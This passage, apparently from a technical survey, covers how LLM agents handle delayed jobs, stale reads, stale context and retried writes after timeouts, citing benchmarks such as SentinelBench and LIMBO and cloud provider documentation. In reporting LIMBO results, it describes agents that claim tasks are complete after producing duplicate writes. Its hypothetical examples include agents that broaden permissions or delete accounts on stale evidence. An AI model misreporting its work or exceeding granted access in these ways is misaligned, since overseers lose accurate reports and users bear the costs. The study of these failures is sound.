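Ending a turn can also stop the job. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a process that a Claude Code subagent had started in background mode ended when the subagent returned. The same process ran to completion when the subagent launched it with the shell's background commands. An export on a remote server would keep running after the turn ended, but a local script might not.

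Zeng and colleagues describe a similar loss in a scheduling task. Qwen3.5 27B, acting as the main agent, gave its final answer while one of the two required sets of plans was still in a subagent's workspace. The shutdown cancelled the subagent, and the plans were missing at the final check. The main agent passed in the paired run, where it received everything together.

Other agents stop waiting too soon. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites, where scripted events take place over ten minutes. For example, an agent might have to watch a jobs page and apply when a role mentions Kubernetes. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it doesn't report back before time runs out.

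GPT-5.4 passed 70 percent of these 20 tasks with an ordinary `sleep` tool and 95 percent with `wait_for`, a tool that returns when the page meets a described condition or a time limit expires. The logs of the early stops show that the model sometimes checked, found that the condition had not been met, and reported that instead of waiting longer.

GPT-4o and the small Qwen 3.5 9B passed 95 to 100 percent of the same tasks, although they completed fewer than half of all 100 tasks. An agent that gets stuck and never files a report also passes, so these pass rates don't mean the two models are more likely to wait for a job to finish.

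In the monitoring tasks, the agent is waiting for an outside event that may never come, often with no deadline, so it can make sense to give up at some point. An export, by contrast, has a status and usually a lifetime, so the agent has a better basis for deciding whether to keep waiting.

### Polling without limit

Yang and colleagues also studied how agents wait in everyday work, using logs from six developers at one company who used Claude Code and Codex. The logs contained 52,953 shell calls, 81 of which the harness ended at a time limit. Two annotators, working independently, agreed that 27 of these were loops the agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or the output of a background task.

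Such a loop saves tokens, but it fails when the harness's time limit is shorter than the job. Yang and colleagues report that Codex CLI returns control to the model after 10 seconds, mini-SWE-agent kills the command after 30, and Claude Code moves it to the background after 120. A loop that waited for the ten-minute export would outlast all three limits. Even when the harness reports a timeout, the agent can't be sure that the command has stopped. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness reported a timeout after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished its work.

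The agents in the developers' logs also issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive, about one for every 18 shell calls. Some of these checks were probably useful, but Yang and colleagues don't separate them from the wasteful ones. A stalled process can stay alive indefinitely, so an agent that checks nothing else has no reason to stop checking. The sample covers a single team, so the rate may well differ elsewhere.

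SentinelBench puts a price on frequent checking. Agents with the `sleep` tool typically slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. Maldaner and colleagues then stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes and ran GPT-5.4 again:

| GPT-5.4 | `sleep` | `wait_for` |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost per task, 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median cost per task, 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Tasks completed, 10 minutes | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
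| Tasks completed, 40 minutes | 56 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Median reaction time, 40 minutes | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

Most failures with `sleep` at 40 minutes came from agents giving up too early, so the same setup produced both excessive checking and premature stopping. In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a shorter account of the work, Maldaner and colleagues describe current agents as swinging between these two extremes. The `wait_for` tool had drawbacks too. It reacted more slowly, and in the ten-minute version it did worse on tasks where the agent had to keep opening messages or pages to find its target.

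*The Agent Board* (2026) reports a simulation with much longer waits, using one small language model and a simulated remote job. Simple polling used 273 tokens for a ten-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour job. The longer job lasted 144 times as long but used about 557 times as many tokens, because the model repeatedly reread earlier text. The paper proposes a shared board instead, where the agent leaves a note about its task and resumes when the job ends. This used about 920 tokens whatever the length of the job, which was more than polling used for the ten-minute job but far less than it used for the 24-hour one.

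Even an agent that spaces its polls well needs a limit on how long to keep polling. If the export stalls at invoice 31,000 and its status stays `working`, the polling schedule alone won't make the agent stop. The limit could be the job's lifetime, a deadline from the user or a maximum time without any change in the progress count.

### Delay or too many tasks?

AsyncTool and Async-RBench both test agents on several tasks at once, so a low score may have little to do with delay. On AsyncTool, for example, GPT-4.1 got 67.14 percent of individual sub-tasks right but scored only 38.06 percent overall. If its successes were independent, it would get both tasks right in about 45 percent of pairs and all three right in about 30 percent of trios. Across the test's 252 pairs and 460 trios, that averages roughly 36 percent, so the lower overall score is about what one would expect when every task in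 a group has to succeed.

Delay may still have lowered the 67 percent. To find out how much it matters, Shi and colleagues ran four open models on the same instances with immediate answers. They report the results by number and type of task. Weighting these by the number of instances gives the following overall scores:

| Model | Immediate answers | Delayed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1 | 6.0 |
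| GLM-4 9B | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.7 | 31.0 |

Delay cut the scores of the three weaker models by more than half and the score of the strongest by about a fifth. Adding a third task had a comparable effect. With immediate answers, the same four models scored between 34 and 58 percent lower on three tasks than on two.

The appendix also gives results for other delays, which are less consistent. When every result took two turns to arrive, GPT-4.1 fell from 38.06 to 26.40 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 28.93 to 14.61, but Qwen-Max rose from 25.56 to 30.76. With a random delay of zero or one turn, GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, which is lower than in the main experiment even though the average wait was shorter.

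The test's design may explain some of this. The printed instructions require one function call in every reply until all the tasks are complete, and they offer no format for waiting. Suppose an agent has two tasks and each result takes two turns. It starts the first task on turn one and the second on turn two. On turn three neither result has arrived, but the agent must still call something. It can make a harmless extra call, but following the instructions literally may push it into the error that the benchmark is meant to detect. Unfamiliarity with the format also seems to matter, since adding one worked example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.26 to 6.74 and Qwen2.5 72B's from 31.0 to 34.6.

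Async-RBench has a better comparison for newer agents. Zeng and colleagues ran 200 tasks in two ways, delivering the subagents' reports either one at a time while the main agent worked or all together once every subagent had finished. Average success was 26.0 percent with separate delivery and 29.7 percent with joint delivery. All nine agents did worse with separate delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. But even with joint delivery they failed about 70 percent of the time, so most of the difficulty didn't come from how the reports were delivered. The subagents also ran again each time and could produce different reports, so delivery may not explain the whole gap.

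Zeng and colleagues separately scored how each agent handled one particular report. Half the score depends on the outcome and half on the agent's actions, such as making the necessary changes, leaving valid work alone and repeating the right checks. The agents averaged between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100, while scripted solutions, tested against three of the agents, scored 96.4 to 98.8. The lowest averages were for duplicate reports (8.6) and failed subagents (12.2).

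Those averages combine two kinds of failure, because a run scores zero whether it ends before the report arrives or mishandles the report. Adding an instruction to rebuild the plan after every report raised three agents' scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. The researchers didn't check whether the agents followed the instruction, so it is unclear whether replanning doesn't help or the agents didn't do it.

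SentinelBench avoids competing tasks because the agent has only one thing to watch for, and the two versions differ only in how they wait. GPT-5.4's early stops are therefore good evidence of a weakness in waiting itself. They are weaker evidence of a failure to understand delay, because in the logged examples the model correctly identified that nothing had happened yet. A developer could test the two errors of belief in a similar way by giving an agent only the invoice export and changing only whether the first call returns the finished file or a job handle.

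## Stale reads after writes

An agent can change a record, receive a confirmation, then read the record back and get the old version. This is a stale read, and the response usually looks the same as a current one. Polling a job returns a status that is accurate when it arrives, but ordinary reads often don't guarantee this.

### What eventual consistency guarantees

Werner Vogels's 2008 blog post *Eventually Consistent* gives the usual definition of eventual consistency, which is that if nobody makes further updates to an object, every read will eventually return the last value written. He uses "inconsistency window" for the time from a write until every reader is sure to see the new value. A read may return the new value at any point in that window, and the next read may still return the old one.

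The definition of eventual consistency sets no deadline for a write to reach every copy of the data. If nothing fails, an engineer can work out the longest time reads could stay stale from the network delays, the load and the number of copies, but an agent rarely knows any of these.

Under strong consistency, by contrast, every read after a completed write returns the new value, whichever client does the reading. Session guarantees lie between the two and cover only what one client sees during one series of requests. Vogels considers two of them especially useful.

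*Read your own writes* means that a client never sees a version older than its own latest change. Without it, this can happen:

```
write  customer 8, address = "12 Elm Street"  ->  saved
read   customer 8                             ->  address = "4 Oak Road"
```

Users of Grapevine, an early replicated mail system, sometimes changed a password and then got an "invalid password" response, because the login program had contacted a server that the change hadn't reached.

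*Monotonic reads* means that once a client has seen a value, it never sees an older one. Without it, this can happen:

```
read   invoice 17  ->  status = "paid"
read   invoice 17  ->  status = "open"
```

The second trace is ambiguous, since a colleague could have reopened the invoice between the two reads. Version numbers would show whether that happened. A client that remembers the latest version it has seen can also discard anything older. Vogels notes that some clients provide both guarantees themselves this way.

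More often, the service provides session guarantees by sending all of a client's requests to the same server. The guarantees then last only as long as the session. A harness that opens a new session for each tool call may lose them, and the model would have no way to detect this.

### Why services accept lag

Services keep several copies of their data, called replicas, to survive failures and share the work of answering reads. If a service waits for every replica to confirm a write, the write takes as long as the slowest replica and fails when any replica is down. Waiting for only one makes writes faster and more reliable, but leaves the other replicas briefly out of date.

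When a network break cuts some servers off from the rest, they can either refuse requests or keep serving them with data that may be old. Amazon's shopping cart keeps accepting items on both sides of the break, and its software merges the two versions afterwards.

Caches also cause lag. A cache keeps temporary copies of data so that the service doesn't have to fetch it repeatedly, and it may keep returning an old value until the copy expires or the service replaces it.

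Search indexes are another common source of stale reads, because services often update them after the write has finished. An index is a separate structure, built from the main records, that lets a service find records by their contents. Chargebee, a billing company, similarly accepts a short delay before writes appear in its lists in exchange for efficient filtering and paging across many records, according to its *Read consistency*.

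### How likely a read is to miss a write

Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, calculate the risk for replicated databases. Suppose a database keeps *N* copies of each item. It confirms a write once *W* copies have it, and it answers a read by asking *R* copies and returning the newest value among them. If it chooses the copies at random and the write hasn't yet spread any further, a read misses the write only when all *R* copies come from the *N* − *W* that lack it:

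P(stale) = C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three copies, one written and one read, the chance is C(2, 1) / C(3, 1) = 2/3. These were the default settings of Cassandra, a widely used database, at the time of the study. Writing to two copies before confirming the write lowers the chance to 1/3. Writing to two and reading from two lowers it to zero, because any two pairs drawn from three copies must overlap. The copies read always include at least one that was written when *R* + *W* is greater than *N*.

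In practice, a database like Cassandra sends each write to all *N* copies and simply doesn't wait for all of them to confirm, so the risk falls with time. Bailis and colleagues give a general expression for this. It becomes much simpler if each remaining copy receives the write after an independent, exponentially distributed delay with mean *m*. The chance that a given copy still lacks the write after time *t* is then e^(−*t*/*m*), and a stale read requires all *R* copies to lack it:

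P(stale at *t*) = C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*) × e^(−*Rt*/*m*)

With *N* = 3, *W* = 1 and a mean delay of ten seconds, the chances are:

| Time since the write | Reading one copy | Reading two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 seconds | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| 20 seconds | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| 30 seconds | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| 60 seconds | 0.17% | 0.0002% |

An agent that reads one copy must wait about 6.5 times the mean delay, or 65 seconds here, before the chance of a stale read falls to one in a thousand. The more detailed simulation by Bailis and colleagues gives the same multiple, with 99.9 percent of reads current after 65 milliseconds when the mean write delay was 10 milliseconds. Immediately after the write, 41 percent of reads were current, compared with 33 percent from the formula, because the write keeps spreading while the read request is on its way.

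Those delays are in milliseconds, and the production figures are of the same order. At one company, weaker consistency settings cut combined read and write latency at the 99.9th percentile from 230 to 43.3 milliseconds, and a read 202 milliseconds after a write had a 99.9 percent chance of being up to date. An agent that takes two seconds per turn would almost never see a stale read from this lag, but one that writes programs with several calls in a row, as SynthAPI's does, might. For most agents, caches and search indexes are probably the bigger problem, since their lag can last for minutes.

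Some writes become visible all at once after a fixed delay. In the invoice example, the sent-mail search lags by 120 seconds, so every search misses the message until then and finds it afterwards. An agent that searches at 10, 20 and 40 seconds learns no more from three empty results than from one.

### What providers document

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, which it calls instances. An agent can launch an instance, receive its ID, use that ID in the next command and get the error `InvalidInstanceID.NotFound`. Amazon's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that the instance may still exist despite this error. The same error can follow a command to terminate an instance, which may still be running. An agent that takes the error as confirmation of termination could leave the customer paying for an unwanted server.

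AWS advises callers to check an instance's status repeatedly, increasing the wait between checks from a couple of seconds to a few minutes. It also suggests waiting between commands even after a check returns the right answer, since the next command may reach a server that isn't up to date. Terminated instances still count towards the customer's limit for a while, so an agent that replaces instances quickly may get a "limit exceeded" error when it is within the limit.

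Changes to permissions have to reach every server that checks them. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a guide to the company's permission system, attributes the delay to caches and copying between data centres, and advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they depend on it. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a policy change in Google's equivalent system typically takes about two minutes, and a change to group membership takes several minutes or even hours. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them, so a test soon after a removal may show access that is about to end.

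Reads in DynamoDB, an AWS database, are eventually consistent by default. AWS's *Why doesn't my DynamoDB GetItem operation return the latest data* describes a write that returns HTTP 200, followed by a read that fails to find the item. A caller can request a strongly consistent read by setting `ConsistentRead` to true, except on global secondary indexes, which let callers look items up by other fields. An agent can use this option only if the developer who wrapped DynamoDB as a tool included that parameter.

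In *Search*, the payments company Stripe tells developers not to search for something they have just written and recommends list requests instead. At Chargebee, lists may lag, but retrieving a single record always returns its current state. An agent that had learned from Stripe to list instead of search would wrongly do the same at Chargebee unless the tool descriptions specified which reads were current.

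A single Stripe search response can mix old and new data, because the search filters payments by a cached status but returns their latest status. A search for `requires_capture` payments may return some marked `succeeded`. An agent that relied on the filter without checking the returned status could try to capture a payment twice. Stripe's *Data freshness* describes a much longer delay for Sigma, Stripe's tool for querying account data in SQL.

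| Read | Documented lag | More current alternative |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, default read | Usually seconds, according to AWS | Strongly consistent read, at twice the cost |
| Stripe search | Under a minute, or longer during an outage | List request |
| Stripe Sigma | About three hours for API activity | Stripe's ordinary API |
| Chargebee list | "Short", with no figure | Retrieving the record itself |

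Amazon S3, a file storage service, is now strongly consistent, although older accounts often use it as their main example of eventual consistency. AWS's *Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications* (2020) announced the change on 1 December 2020. Before then, S3 could store a file safely and still leave it out of some reads and listings for a short time. AWS's *Amazon S3 Update* confirms that strong consistency covers reads, writes and listings, for both new and existing files.

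S3's old lag came mainly from a cache of information about each file. As Vogels explains in All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a write could occasionally pass through one part of the cache while a read queried another. Amazon kept the cache but added a component that tracks every write. Each read now uses this component to check whether the cached entry is out of date and, if it is, goes to the underlying storage.

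A model may still have learned S3's old behaviour from text written before the change. An environment that simulated S3 with stale reads would reinforce what the model learned and teach agents to wait out a delay that no longer exists.

### Stale context and other people's changes

An agent can also work from old data when every read was correct. Suppose it reads a customer's address on turn 3 and the address changes on turn 10. The result from turn 3 is still in the prompt on turn 15, and the model may rely on it. This is stale context. The remedy is different from the remedy for a stale read, and so is the agent's best response when a third party has made the change:

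| Situation | Example | Does reading again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale read | The agent saves a new address, but its next read reaches a copy without it | Only after the lag has passed |
| Stale context | The agent relies on an address it read before a change | Yes, if the new read is current |
| Someone else's change | The agent saves an address, then a colleague replaces it | Yes, but the agent's own write did succeed |

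The last two often occur together, since the agent may not know about a colleague's change until it reads the record again. But an agent can also create stale context on its own if it changes a record and later relies on what it read before the change.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define stale context formally. An observation *oᵢ*, made at step *i* by reading a resource *R*, is stale at step *j* if it is still in the context *Cʲ* and differs from what a read would return now:

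stale(*oᵢ*, *j*) ⟺ *oᵢ* ∈ *Cʲ* and *oᵢ* ≠ readⱼ(*R*)

This definition works for a file on one computer. With lagging replicas, the new read may return an older value than the original observation, and the definition would then label that observation stale even though it was correct.

Liu and colleagues tested the problem on 40 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from several documents. They put the documents in a folder and replaced at least one necessary fact with a plausible false one, such as a different year or name. As soon as the agent read the false version, a program restored the true one. The agent could search, list and read files before answering, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored text.

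Liu and colleagues compared unaided agents with agents given one of three kinds of support. An *alert* added a line to the transcript saying that a file had changed. A *diff* tool showed the old and new text side by side, and the harness rejected any answer until the agent had seen the latest comparison. Their proposed system, Concord, corrected the prompt directly. It replaced the old text with the new if the edit was small, and otherwise removed the old text and required the agent to read the file again.

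| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Diff | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| Files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

The bottom row shows that the models could answer every question when the files stayed the same. The low scores without help aren't evidence of carelessness, because the models had no sign that a file had changed and reading a file once is normally reasonable.

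In 18 of GLM 5.2's 40 runs with the alert, the agent reread a file after the alert appeared, and it answered 17 of those correctly. In the other 22 it didn't reread, and it got only six right. In 14 of those 22, the alert appeared only when the agent was already trying to answer. The alert contained the information the agent needed, but it often came too late or didn't prompt the agent to check. The diff tool largely fixed this by making the check compulsory, though runs with it used about 70 percent more tokens than runs with no help.

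Concord's perfect score is partly due to how it was tested. The prototype detects only edits made through one patching function, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other edits would need broader detection. It also doesn't correct summaries or plans the agent has already written from the old text, which could be a serious problem in longer tasks.

The experiment doesn't test replica lag either. Each file had a single copy, so rereading it always returned the current contents, which is why the agents that reread did so well. With a lagging replica, an agent could correctly respond to the alert by rereading the file and still get the old value. An automatic refresh could do more harm by replacing a correct result in the prompt with an older one. To avoid that, it would need version numbers or a read that the service guarantees to be current.

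When several agents share data, stale reads and stale context can occur in the same task. For example, one agent may update a customer's address while another keeps retrieving the old one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure stale propagation and measures the lag in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for agents. Checking in occasional batches suggested that new entries took tens of seconds to appear. Checking each entry at short intervals, in the service's "strong" write mode, showed a lag only about as long as one search. An agent that checks every 30 seconds could overestimate lag in the same way.

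Vogels describes causal consistency, a guarantee that would help here. Once one process has notified another of an update, the second process's reads will return the updated value. But agents usually communicate through their prompts, which the storage service can't access, so it may be unable to detect when the guarantee should apply.

### The errors that follow

Stale data does the most harm when an agent acts on it. The following examples are hypothetical, based on behaviour that providers document, and don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

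An agent can overwrite newer data. Suppose a colleague has just corrected a customer's address, and the agent has to update the phone number with a tool that saves the whole record:

```
colleague saves  address = "12 Elm Street", phone = "0100"
agent reads      address = "4 Oak Road",    phone = "0100"
agent saves      address = "4 Oak Road",    phone = "0199"
```

The agent has changed the phone number as instructed but also erased the colleague's correction. Reading the record back wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent expects to see the old address. Stale context can cause the same error. A tool that saved only the phone number would prevent the error, and so would a service that rejected any write based on an outdated version of the record.

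An agent can also undo a change that worked. Suppose it gives a contractor permission to read one folder, tests the permission five seconds later and gets "access denied". It concludes that the permission was too narrow, removes it and grants access to the whole drive. Two minutes later the test succeeds. The narrow permission would have worked by then too, but the transcript seems to show that the contractor needed the broader one. Similarly, an agent that revokes a permission and still sees access might delete the contractor's account when it only needed to wait.

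Agents may also take the absence of a record as proof that a write failed. How much an empty result reveals depends on the lag. Let *q* be the chance, before the agent looks, that the write happened, and let *s* be the chance that a read would miss it. After an empty result, the chance that the write happened is

*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose a write times out and *q* is one half. If you read one copy of the three-copy database above immediately after the write and find nothing, there is still a 40 percent chance that the write happened. If you find nothing after 30 seconds, the chance is only about 3 percent, so the empty result is fairly good evidence that the write failed.

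In the invoice example, the agent searches sent mail ten seconds after the timeout, which is within the 120-second lag, so *s* is 1 and the chance stays at one half. If the agent sends the email again, there is an even chance that the accountant gets two. The next section covers experiments that measured how often this error occurs.

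## Resubmitted work: timeouts, late commits and idempotency keys

The timed-out email to the accountant may never have gone out, or it may have gone out and only the mail service's response got lost. The service may also still be working on the request and send the email a minute later.

### What a timeout leaves open

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five states that a write can be in when the agent reads the response:

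| Hidden state | In the invoice example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No message went out | Send it |
| Committed | The message went out, but the reply got lost | Nothing |
| Late | The message will go out after the agent has stopped waiting | Nothing |
| Partial | In a batch of messages, only the first half went out | Send the rest |
| Duplicated | The network delivered the request twice, and two messages went out | Nothing it does now can help |

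A timeout is equally consistent with the first three states, and also with the fourth if the request was a batch. The fifth usually comes with an ordinary success message.

A late commit is easy to confuse with a stale read, in which the message exists but the search misses it. With a late commit, the search can correctly find nothing because the message goes out afterwards. *FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark of payment decisions, has a tool that reads the authoritative log directly, with no lag. While a payment is pending, the tool still returns "unknown" because there is no outcome yet. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that an accurate read showing no record doesn't make a retry safe while an earlier request may still be running.

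Server errors can be just as ambiguous as timeouts. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an HTTP 500 error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven. In another, it paid Alex again without looking. The extra payment emptied the user's balance, so the agent charged the last coworker's $200 to the user's card. Both attempts passed the benchmark's original checks, which covered who received money and the size of each payment.

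Lia and Dipta planted similar errors in hundreds of tasks and counted a run as mishandled if the agent repeated a write that had happened or never redid one that hadn't. Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled 11.8 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra 12.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 77.5 percent. These figures overstate the damage, because across all 16 models the repeat took effect a second time in 41 percent of the mishandled runs, and in most of the others the app rejected it. The test also had no late commits, so an agent that checked before retrying would always have found out correctly whether the write had happened.

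### What an idempotency key guarantees

An idempotency key lets the agent repeat a request without first finding out what happened. The caller makes up a label, sends it with the first attempt and sends the same label with every repeat:

```
charge $50, key "invoice-17"  ->  timeout
charge $50, key "invoice-17"  ->  the original charge
```

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how idempotency keys work in version 1 of its payments API. Once a request starts executing, Stripe saves the status code and body of its response and returns them for any repeat with the same key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if a charge succeeds but the reply is lost, the second call returns the saved reply and the customer pays once.

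The protection depends on several conditions, most of which Stripe's *Advanced error handling* sets out:

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The repeat has the same key | A new key can start a second payment |
| The repeat has the same parameters | Stripe returns an error |
| The first attempt is no longer running | Stripe returns a 409 error, and the caller should wait and try again with the same key |
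| The repeat comes within 24 hours | Stripe may have deleted the key, so the repeat can start a second payment |

If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells callers not to retry with either the old key or a new one. They should instead look for the payment, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and check the webhook events. A long-running agent could easily miss this deadline, for example if it resumes on Monday after a payment timed out on Friday.

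An idempotency key added only to the retry can't protect the original request, as Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench*, a test of retry decisions that a later section covers.

Stripe's software libraries can generate an idempotency key and reuse it for their own internal retries, but a developer who retries across separate library calls has to create and store the key. An agent's retry is normally a new tool call, so a payment tool that relies on the library to generate keys would probably send a different one each time and give the agent no protection.

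An agent also can't always learn what happened by repeating a request with the same key. In version 1 of Stripe's API, a request that ended in a 500 error returns the same saved error on every repeat, even if it had side effects. An agent might then try a new key, which Stripe warns against until the caller has resolved the original outcome. In version 2, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, Stripe retries the failed work when the request is repeated and returns an updated response, and the key works for 30 days.

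Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured separately whether a harness prevented duplicate writes and whether it could determine a write's outcome after a crash. Xu replayed saved model responses through the harness and crashed it at chosen points. In 100 trials on each of two computers, the crash came after a write had taken effect but before the harness had recorded it. When Xu switched off the step that looks up the write after a restart, idempotency keys still prevented every duplicate, but the harness couldn't determine the outcome of any of the writes. With the step on, it determined all of them.

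Some writes can be retried safely without an idempotency key. One of Xu's operations changed a case's status only if the case was still in the expected state. When the reply was lost and a simple harness resent the request, the service rejected it because the status had already changed. The same harness repeated every alert and ticket write. An email has no earlier state to check, so this method wouldn't help the invoice agent.

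### LIMBO's services and faults

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how agents behave when they can't tell what happened to a write. It simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployments. The tasks come from twelve templates. In one, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a team.

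Only billing and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys. The email service has the same contract as the one in the invoice example, and it cannot recall a sent message.

The agent can call `wait` to advance a virtual clock. It can also ask a simulated human operator, who sees what really happened to each failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent ends the episode with a report that includes a status and a list of any operations it is unsure about.

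LIMBO injects a fault into one chosen write per episode. There are twelve kinds:

- four timeouts, in which the write never happens, has already happened, happens 90 simulated seconds after the request, or happens after a random delay
- two HTTP 500 errors, one before the write takes effect and one after
- a timeout halfway through a batch
- redelivery, in which the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees a normal success
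- four plain failures, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, in which nothing has happened and the error is clear

The agent sees the same timeout, byte for byte, whether or not the write happened. To check that nothing else revealed the outcome, Li compared agents' first actions after a timeout in matched episodes where the write had and hadn't happened. The actions agreed in 87 percent of pairs, at least as often as in two runs of the same episode (82 percent).

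The environment scores the agent from an effect ledger, a hidden record of every write that took effect. A duplicate write counts even if the agent later undoes it, since a customer refunded for a double charge still paid twice for a while. If requests are still in progress when the agent files its report, the environment lets them finish before scoring, so the agent can't keep a late commit out of its score by finishing early.

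### Results by fault

Li ran 25,930 episodes in all, with nine models from five providers. (A later section compares the effects of the model, the harness and the tool contract.) The main experiment used a simple harness and 7,484 episodes. The six models that Li classes as frontier models produced duplicates at these rates:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
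|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | HTTP 500 | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% |
| It took effect twice through redelivery | Success | 74% |

These are rates among episodes where the fault occurred, so they don't show how often agents duplicate work in ordinary use. They also depend on LIMBO's mix of tools, since some writes accept an idempotency key and others are harmless when repeated.

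The figure for lost replies is low because frontier models nearly always checked for the write after a timeout before trying again. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, produced duplicates in 18 percent of these episodes and in 47 percent of those with the misleading server error. When the write had never happened, agents completed the task 99 percent of the time and almost never produced a duplicate, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by refusing to retry.

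The same check fails when the original request commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted a post to a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and submitted it again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, asked the operator and ended up with one post.

Astra had the lowest duplicate rate under late commits, at 25 percent, and Grok 4.7 had the highest of the frontier models, at 72 percent. Each model had few such episodes, and the 95 percent interval for Astra runs from 13 to 42 percent.

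Some agents waited, but not long enough. In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and every episode ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a lagging read. They waited out the documented lag from the time of the error, but the lag didn't start until the original request took effect.

Even a cautious agent fails under redelivery because it gets no error to react to. Eight of the nine models had almost the same rate, 74 or 75 percent, which makes sense if the result depends mainly on whether the write accepted an idempotency key.

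Each task's instructions ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Li ran matching episodes without that sentence on six models. Duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a check could resolve and from 58 to 71 percent for late commits. Most users don't add such a sentence, so the main results may be too favourable.

Agents seldom reported the problem. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had a duplicate, and 90 percent of them ended with the agent claiming that the task was complete. In 80 percent, the agent also listed nothing as uncertain. Some of these claims were understandable, because an agent gets no sign that a request was redelivered. Others followed a visible error. For example, GPT-5.4 mini got a 500 error when it sent an announcement email, immediately sent it again and reported the task as completed, although both messages had gone out.

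### Why checking can't settle a late commit

Li proves that no agent can solve this problem by checking alone. Suppose a write that doesn't accept an idempotency key times out. The request either never executes or executes *δ* seconds after the timeout. A read shows a write only after a lag of *λ* seconds, and the agent acts only on what it observes.

1. In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again. Suppose it always does so within *T* seconds of the timeout.
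2. In the second world, no read can show the original write until *δ* + *λ* seconds have passed. Until then, the agent sees exactly what it would see in the first world.
3. If *T* is less than *δ* + *λ*, the agent therefore sends the request again in the second world too.
4. The original request also takes effect, so the write happens twice.

Li states the result for *δ* > *T* + *λ*, but these steps need only *δ* + *λ* > *T*, which covers more cases. Suppose the agent waits out a 120-second lag before trying again, so *T* is about 120, and the original request takes effect after 90 seconds. Li's condition excludes this case because it requires a delay of more than 240 seconds. But the write won't show up in a read until 90 + 120 = 210 seconds, so the agent still sends a duplicate.

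If *δ* has no upper limit, every finite *T* is too short in some world. An agent can avoid duplicates by never retrying, but then it fails whenever the first request was lost. The proof also doesn't apply if the agent can ask someone who can see inside the service, because the answer provides evidence that no ordinary read can.

A documented limit on processing time would make checking safe. If the service guaranteed that every request would finish or fail within Δ seconds, the agent could wait Δ + *λ* seconds, read once and act on the result. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

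If the agent uses the same idempotency key for every retry, it doesn't need to know what happened to the original request. It resends the request until the service acknowledges it, so the request takes effect at least once. Every copy has the same key, including a late original or a redelivered one, so the service applies at most one of them.

This second proof assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The service must also keep the key until the agent gets its acknowledgement. Version 1 of Stripe's API doesn't quite meet these conditions. If it saved a 500 error, an agent following the rule would get the same error until the key expired, and the next attempt could then start a second payment. Version 2 comes closer, because repeating a request can finish the failed work.

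Li tested the rule in a variant of LIMBO where every write accepted a key. Agents repeated a late request with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those repeats caused a duplicate. Two agents changed the key when they tried again, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both caused duplicates.

### Strong, lagging and missing read paths

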